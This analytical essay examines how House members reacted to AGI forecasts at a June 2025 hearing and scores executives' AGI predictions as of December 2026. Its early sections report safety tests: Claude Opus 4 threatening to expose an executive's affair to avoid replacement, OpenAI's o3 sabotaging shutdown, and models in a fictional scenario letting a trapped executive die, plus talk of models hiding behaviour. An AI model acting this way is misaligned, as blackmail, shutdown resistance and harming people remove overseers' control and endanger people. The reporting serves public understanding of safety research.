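Most of the alarm that members voiced at the June 25 hearing didn't depend on forecasts of when AGI would arrive. They talked about AI models misbehaving in tests, China getting ahead, and a rogue AI army in a film. But a belief that AGI was close may have made these worries feel more urgent, and Ro Khanna asked one question that was hard to answer without a date for AGI.

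### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a made-up company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the switch was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Jack Clark told the committee, however, that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world.

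Neal Dunn asked Clark about the experiment and cited one of Clark's recent newsletters. Dunn may have combined two tests. In *Import AI 414*, Clark described an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. Palisade gave models math problems and then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. When told to allow the shutdown, every Claude model complied, but OpenAI's o3 ignored or sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, o3 did so in 79 of 100.

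| | Anthropic's test | Palisade's test | Dunn's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 | Several, including OpenAI's o3 | "ChatGPT 4, Claude" |
| What it did | Threatened to reveal an affair | Ignored or sabotaged a shutdown | Tried to avoid shutdown and blackmailed the chief engineer |
| Instructions it defied | None that Clark mentioned | "Explicit instructions to the contrary," in some runs | "Clear instructions to the contrary" |

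Dunn stressed that this was an experiment, but he was bothered by "the idea that my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that a model could hide such behavior, and that checking a single model for it would take one of Anthropic's teams a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

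Neither man mentioned a date in this exchange, and the newsletter issue doesn't give one for powerful AI. Dunn may have had a view on when AGI would arrive, but his worry didn't depend on it.

Raja Krishnamoorthi cited a grimmer test, from a study Anthropic had released five days earlier. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. In the most extreme scenario, which the legal research group LawAI describes in a commentary, an executive named Kyle is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the AI can cancel the emergency alert. Krishnamoorthi said that the AI had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human." Clark answered that models "sometimes" take such actions in edge cases. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. Krishnamoorthi had called it an experiment, but a listener could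 easily have missed that Kyle was fictional.

At least one person at Anthropic wanted the blackmail experiment to have this effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers," with results "visceral enough to land with people." That is one employee's account, and the press also did much to spread the story. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported the result a month before the hearing, and within days Fortune (2025) was discussing the alarm it had caused, so Dunn could have heard about it without reading Clark's newsletter.

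Clark connected the experiment to future systems, calling it "emblematic" of the risks of powerful AI and telling Nathaniel Moran that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. On this view, the experiment shows what could go wrong, and the forecast is an estimate of how soon it might matter. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi took up only the experiment.

### Being first

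Eleven of the 14 members who spoke on June 25 described AI as a race or competition that the United States had to win. The exceptions were Dunn, Khanna and André Carson, an Indiana Democrat. The sample is lopsided because the committee exists to study competition with China and had titled the hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead."

Ritchie Torres wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project," and compared the race against Nazi Germany for an atomic bomb to a race against China for superintelligence. He asked Clark whether this was a false analogy. Clark said it partly was, because private companies had created the most advanced AI and were still building it. But he thought the Manhattan Project had been right to put the key resources inside the United States, which for AI meant energy and computing power.

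A race can feel urgent even if nobody knows how long it is, as in Schmidt's argument about a six-month lead. Mark Beall similarly told Darin LaHood that each country's "relative velocity" mattered as well as its absolute speed, and that the United States could also slow China down. To apply this argument, a member needs to know the size of the gap rather than when the race will end. Torres's only question about timing was how close China was to matching the companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Clark said it was "multiple years" behind.

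A member can compare AI to the Manhattan Project without believing in superintelligence. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" without mentioning AGI or ASI. He cited two examples that already existed, a Chinese military system that he said could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute and a Chinese company, Zhipu, that was trying to get its technology into emerging markets before Western rivals.

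At least one member, Seth Moulton, was worried about losing the AI race to China before he heard the forecasts in 2025. He told the committee that he had written a Boston Globe op-ed two years earlier about the danger of letting adversaries win that race, especially in warfare.

Most of the bills members promoted would be just as useful if AGI were decades away. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips, the No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, and Nunn's AI PLAN Act called for a government-wide strategy. The exception was Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act.

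Talking about China may also have been the most acceptable way for members to express other fears. A member who privately expected AGI by 2027 would have had good reason to talk about beating China at a hearing on that subject, and Brett Guthrie had already taken a similar message from Eric Schmidt in April. So the count shows which argument members preferred to make in public, which may not reflect what worried them most.

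### A film and a bunker

Krishnamoorthi used more props than anyone else at the hearing. Before discussing AGI, he showed a stroke patient who had regained her speech with the help of AI, a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played the *Matrix* clip, in which, as he described it, the last of humankind fights an AI army that has "broken loose from human control." He said the scenario "should be a wake-up call for Congress."

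*The Matrix* came out in 1999, so he can't have learned from it that AGI was a few years away. He or his staff probably chose the clip because everyone in the room would understand it immediately. It shows how he wanted his colleagues to picture the danger, but it's poor evidence of what first persuaded him, since a politician who had reached his view by reading technical reports might well have played the same clip.

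His poster about OpenAI's bunker at least came from recent news, though the remark behind it was about two years old. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that using it would be optional. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, trace the remark to *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao that The Atlantic had excerpted.

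Krishnamoorthi attributed the plan to OpenAI's "chief scientists," but only one man made the remark. The words Krishnamoorthi quoted also appear in the headline of Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, so his staff could have made the poster without reading the book.

The bigger change was to the bunker's purpose. According to Hetzner and Ivanova, Sutskever thought his researchers would need protection because governments would want such a powerful technology. Krishnamoorthi presented the bunker as a sign that AI was unsafe, and said companies should be "building safer AI" instead. Sutskever may have feared both, since he was also known for worrying about safety. But the reason he reportedly gave was closer to rivalry between governments, the committee's usual subject, than to the AI threat in *The Matrix*.

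Sutskever didn't say when OpenAI would release AGI, and Krishnamoorthi didn't ask anyone else.

### A direction without a date

Members may have come to believe that AGI was coming without settling on any particular year. Leach's study of the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings is the best available evidence for this, though it covers an earlier period. She sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found that industry witnesses often claimed, and senators also accepted, that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing American values by building it.

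In his 2023 testimony, Sam Altman treated AI as inevitable without saying so. He contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once," which left out the option of not building it. Senator Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

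Leach argues that industry led senators to think this way, but one of her examples doesn't support that. She quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and then Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, using the same metaphor. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The metaphor is also a cliché that either man could have heard anywhere.

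The study has other limits. Leach coded the passages alone, and because she picked her examples by hand, they can't show how many senators thought AI was inevitable or how many disagreed. She says ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses. The study also can't show what House members believed in 2025.

Still, several members talked that way on June 25. Torres assumed some country would reach ASI, and Dunn assumed there would be an "AGI world." Jill Tokuda said the unreliable models of 2025 were probably "the simplest of systems that we will ever have to deal with." Her remark implies steady progress toward something harder to control, and it would be equally true whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2050.

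But although these members expected someone to build AGI, not all of them thought Congress was powerless. Krishnamoorthi wanted to prevent the release of any AGI until people knew it was safe, and Moulton wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

A sense of where AI was heading also can't explain why members seemed more concerned in 2025 than before, because Leach found it in hearings from 2023. When Transformer reported that Washington was waking up to AGI, it also wrote "We've been here before," pointing to the spring of 2023, though it thought the new interest was more grounded. The greater concern must have come from something that changed after 2023. DeepSeek had made China look closer to catching up, and Anthropic had published its alarming experiments. Executives were also predicting AGI within a year or two, so forecasts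 remain a possible cause.

### The case for timing

The members' urgency is hard to explain unless they thought AGI was fairly near. Dusty Johnson told the committee that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention." Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now." Few people would say that about something they thought was many decades away. Krishnamoorthi was drafting a bill specifically about AGI, which he probably would not have done if he thought it was fifty years off.

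This suggests that these members loosely believed AGI might come within their careers or lifetimes, but it doesn't show that they expected it in two years. Johnson, for example, worried that too much attention to safety would slow the country down, and said, "We should have some urgency about winning this." Clark disagreed that safety and speed were in conflict, and compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have seat belts and airbags. Both were arguing about how to win, and neither argument depended on when AGI would arrive.

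Congress's slowness can also make a distant event seem urgent. Moulton pointed out that social media was 20 years old and that Congress was only now recognizing its dangers. If lawmakers need 20 years to respond to a technology, they should start early even if AGI won't arrive until 2045. When Clark told him it was hard to emphasize "how short the timeline is to act here," Moulton already had a reason to agree that didn't depend on Clark's forecast.

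Khanna's exchange with Clark about safety tests is the strongest evidence that timing mattered. After Clark said agreed tests had to come before any decision on outside verification, Khanna asked who would design them. Clark said companies and government experts, including people from defense and intelligence, should design them together. Khanna then asked, "And by when do you think that needs to be done?"

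Khanna was asking for a deadline for the tests, and any sensible deadline depends on when the systems that need testing will exist. Clark based his answer, ideally within a year, on his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. If he had expected it in 2040, he could have recommended a much later deadline.

Khanna evidently thought the timing of the tests mattered, but he may not have had AGI in mind when he asked. His first question was about "high-risk AI applications," which could include systems already in use. He then turned to jobs and said unemployment among college graduates in their twenties had been just as high under President Biden, at 15 percent, so that worry didn't depend on a forecast either.

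## How sound were the forecasts Congress was given?

Most of the dates executives gave for AGI had not arrived by December 5, 2026, so it is too early to judge them. Eric Schmidt's short-range forecast about AI mathematicians seems to have come true roughly on schedule, while Elon Musk's first date for AI smarter than any person passed without such an AI appearing. The witnesses who doubted short timelines in 2025 gave members good reasons to be unsure when AGI would arrive, but few reasons to expect it later.

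### What the doubters said

Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings came closest to challenging short timelines directly. On September 17, 2025, she told Nancy Mace's subcommittee that people like her were "far more skeptical of AGI" and of existential threats "for the foreseeable future simply because we just do not know enough." When John McGuire asked her when the singularity would come, she said the idea was still "a little bit more hypothetical in its framing," according to the House Oversight Committee transcript.

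Her reason is a good one to distrust a precise date, but it doesn't favor a late date over an early one, because someone who knows too little to predict AGI in 2027 also knows too little to rule it out. To argue for a later date, she would have needed a claim about AI itself, for example that current systems lack something researchers don't know how to add, but she made no such claim at the hearing.

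Turner Lee was more concerned that talk of the future would distract Congress from harm that AI was already doing. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025) described a child welfare tool that disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations. Social workers rejected its risk ratings a third of the time. Congress would have reason to fix that whether AGI was two years away or fifty, but it could also prepare for AGI at the same time. Her recommendation to monitor "the unknowns in AI" was close to Samuel Hammond's request that the government monitor the most advanced systems.

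Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association agreed with Turner Lee that the singularity would come later than 2026. She said that a human in the loop was still important and that AI was adding to what people could do. These remarks described AI in September 2025 and did not address how fast it would change. Her association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, also wanted Congress to pause enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. Such a pause is easier to defend if AI changes slowly, so she had an interest in a long timeline, though she did not link the two.

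Hammond, who expected AGI sooner than either of them, gave the subcommittee a more specific reason for doubt. He said that even if AI did all the research on new AI, progress might remain "bottlenecked by the availability of compute, data, and energy." He also thought current systems might be only one or two breakthroughs away from ones that could keep learning without limit, but nobody asked him which possibility was more likely.

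In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Thomas Mahnken (2025) wrote that it was hard or impossible to predict how AI would develop and "when and how it will be adopted." The "when" referred to adoption, and he left it out of the spoken version. His statement never mentions AGI. A member could accept all of it and still expect powerful AI by early 2027, as Jack Clark did, because a company can build a system years before most of the economy uses it. Mahnken also didn't think uncertainty was a reason to slow down. He thought the United States could fail in two ways, one of which was to "take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it.

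On May 21, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from four witnesses about AI regulation, and much of the argument was over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said this was "an industry that has fooled us once," as Hendrix quoted her. She was arguing against the ban, though someone who agreed with her might well distrust the industry's AGI dates too. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce supported the ban, saying, "We should not be in a rush to regulate," because Congress needed to get the rules right. Still, the ban would have run until about 2035, past nearly every date that executives had given for AGI.

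Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, defended the ban at the same hearing but said, "No one wants this to be 10 years, right?" He hoped it would last months. Neither this nor his 2024 remark about lawmakers questioning the dangers of advanced models is about when AGI will arrive, so neither shows that he doubted short timelines. If anything, wanting a national law within months is consistent with expecting AI to change quickly.

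### Stronger arguments for a later date

Researchers have made more detailed arguments against short timelines than these witnesses did. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that today's AI designs can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. On that view, people would have to invent those designs, and no one can plan when that will happen. AI companies may also run short of good human writing to train on, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032.

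People can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. This matters because much of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from researchers' own impressions, and many of those researchers worked for AI companies.

The best reply is that AI has since done work that evidently required new ideas, which weakens the claim that it only recombines old ones. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, though it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. But *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.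 Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, unlike a decision about which new AI design is worth a billion dollars of computing power.

### What executives stood to gain

An executive who says AGI is close may raise money more easily, get more attention from Congress and have more influence over the rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this argument using statements and documents from leading figures in the field. What the paper calls "deep hype" lasts longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. The promised transformation of civilization is set at some vague future time, so nobody can check the promise now, but investors who fear missing out commit their money anyway.

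AGI suits deep hype because people can imagine using it for anything. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts such general technologies with insulin, which has one clear use. If a narrow product fails, its makers struggle to recover, but the makers of a general technology can promise something new. Belsunces Gonçalves also notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private tech startup while experts still disagreed about whether AGI was feasible. On this account, the hype makes regulation start to look obsolete and private companies look like the natural choice to manage the technology.

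Sam Altman's vague promise to the Senate of a decade of "abundant intelligence" fits this description fairly well. Clark's testimony fits less well because he gave a date only about 18 months away. An executive who wanted to make a promise that nobody could check would have done better to choose a distant date, such as 2040. However, Clark's milestone, "a country of geniuses in a data center", is loosely defined, which makes his forecast harder to check even with a firm date.

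Clark also used his forecast to ask for transparency rules and safety tests, which would be odd if he wanted to make regulation look obsolete. He wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that winning the race to powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right." A critic could answer that rules often help the companies big enough to comply with them. Fabrizio told the September hearing that differing state privacy laws gave large companies an advantage because small firms couldn't afford big privacy law firms. Expensive safety tests could have the same effect. So Clark's request for rules is some, but not strong, evidence that he was sincere.

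Hammond told the subcommittee that AGI wasn't marketing hype and that the companies' leaders were "deadly serious" about building it. The former insiders who testified in 2024 said much the same. But the leaders' sincerity doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate, and they may also have profited from them.

Forecasts by people with less to gain are a better test, and Sarma and colleagues found that these had also moved toward earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. In surveys of AI researchers, the median was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. These forecasts support the executives' view that AGI was closer than most people had thought, but not the particular years the executives gave, which were mostly earlier.

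The forecasts also aren't fully independent of one another. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they could be making the same mistake. Some people who bet on AI forecasts may own stakes in AI companies.

The huge investments in AI are harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues treat them as a robust sign that the industry expects rapid progress, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves sees the industry's promises as having helped attract that money. If so, a member who was impressed by both an executive's forecast and the billions invested was treating one belief as two separate pieces of evidence.

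Both accounts could be partly right, because forecasts can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a target that the chip industry planned around. Similarly, an executive who says AGI is three years away may attract the money for the data centers needed to build it by then, so a self-serving forecast could also turn out to be correct.

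### Can anyone forecast AGI?

Sarma and colleagues compared the signals that policymakers use to judge AI progress. They rated specific dates for AGI as the least robust, and growth in computing power, investment and the general shift toward earlier dates as the most robust. A member of Congress would therefore have had better support for saying that experts now expect AGI sooner than they used to than for giving 2027 as the date.

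The main problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because there has been no agreed arrival to check predictions against. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. The dates executives gave Congress in 2025 were sooner than that, which will make them easier to check while those executives are still in their jobs but doesn't make them more accurate.

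Someone who can reliably predict next year's test scores may still be poor at predicting an event that has never happened before. Test scores can also be misleading. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

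An unusual weakness of the RAND report is that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which assesses forecasts of the kind those companies' leaders make. The researchers checked every citation because the models sometimes invented them, and saw no sign that the errors were biased in one direction.

One of the cited forecasts has already been settled. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at only 30 percent. In November 2026, about 14 years before the survey's deadline, a proof made with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that many experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, though a single result can't show that the second group was wrong to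 be doubtful.

The difference between 2027 and 2030 seems to matter for Congress, although Sarma and colleagues say it has little practical consequence and advise officials to treat particular years as tentative. On Clark's schedule, members would have had six to nine months between the first agreed safety tests and the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 instead, they would have had more than three years, enough time to pass a law and correct it. Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest timelines, much of the preparation they recommend wouldn't be ready in time.

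### Does GPT-6 Astra count as AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The model could lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract and draft a tax return. It had also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do such work in the real world without critical errors.

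Reporters disagreed about what OpenAI was claiming about GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI and that "we're there" was Brockman's personal view. Fried's account of the briefing fits Horne's version better. Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* that ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, wouldn't call Astra AGI.

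OpenAI's leaders didn't quite agree with one another, either. *OpenAI押注Astra* (董), a Chinese summary of a TIME article from late August, quoted chief research officer Mark Chen's estimate that the company was "80%" of the way to AGI. Altman said it wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of the year. About a week after the article appeared, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

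Under the stricter test in OpenAI's charter, AI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) offers one way to check this against OpenAI's own research work. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents improved quickly, but an employee who finished fewer than half of such tasks would not be outperforming colleagues.

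Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that Astra could take a research idea, run the experiment and return the results, work that used to take a researcher a week. This doesn't contradict the 46 percent figure, because a system that sometimes completes week-long tasks can still often fail at tasks that take a person an afternoon.

### Scoring the executives' dates

The table leaves out each forecast's "could" or "probably", because a forecast that something *could* happen can hardly turn out wrong. It includes Dario Amodei's date because Helen Toner quoted it to a House subcommittee along with Altman's and Hassabis's.

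| Who | What the forecast was | When | What AI can do now | Score on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students | By April 2026 | Solve some problems that had been open for decades | Met, or missed by a few weeks |
| Musk, in 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | See next row | Missed |
| Musk, in 2025 | The same | 2026 | Beat people at some mathematics, but fail at much ordinary work | Not met, with under four weeks left |
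| Clark | Powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a data center" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Work in teams on research problems, best when a computer can check the answer | Partly met, with time left |
| Amodei | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Code and do mathematics very well, but struggle with tasks that need judgment | Not yet due |
| Schmidt, citing "some people" | Human-level intelligence | 2028 or 2029 | Fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Not yet due |
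| Altman | AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it | By January 2029 | Complete 46 percent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | Not yet due, though Brockman thinks OpenAI is there |
| Hassabis | AGI, undefined in the words Toner quoted | About 2028 to 2030 | The same as for Altman | Not yet due |
| Schmidt, for the industry | Superintelligence, meaning intelligence higher than that of humans | By 2035 | Exceed people in some fields | Not yet due |

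Schmidt's first forecast is the clearest success. In May 2026, 13 months after he testified, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI had probably passed the level of a top graduate student earlier, at least at solving problems, so his forecast may have come true on time. Hammond had told Congress it was "plausible" that superintelligent AI mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025, which now looks at most about a year too early.

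Musk's first date was wrong by his own account, since he was still predicting the same milestone in January 2026. His 2026 date is harder to judge because he gave no test for it. A system that solves problems no mathematician could is arguably already smarter than any individual, but most people would expect the smartest person alive to be able to do a day's office work too.

Mace's version of Musk's forecast, that the "singularity" would come in 2026, looks likely to fail if "singularity" means AI building its own successors without people. AI already does part of that work, but people still direct it. Fried reported that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's Astra, a first for the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks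 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. All three witnesses at Mace's hearing thought 2026 was too early, and so far they have been right.

Clark's forecast is the hardest to score because his definition has two parts. His written testimony first described powerful AI as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities." AI has clearly met that part, judging by how much METR's time horizons have grown since he testified. The second part, a "country of geniuses," is much harder to meet. In a demonstration for customers in August 2026, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem and combined their work into a proof, which looks like a very small version of what Clark described. But such agents are still much better at mathematics than at most other jobs.

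Whether Clark's forecast proves correct will also depend on which of his wordings is judged. If nobody has built powerful AI by early 2027, his forecast that it "could be buildable" by then may still be correct, but the version he used with Ro Khanna, that it "arrives" by then, will be wrong.

It may never be clear whether Altman's date was accurate, because OpenAI can say when it thinks it has reached AGI. If it does so before January 2029, Altman can claim he was right. Hassabis could apply a different definition to the same system and conclude that AGI is still a few years away.
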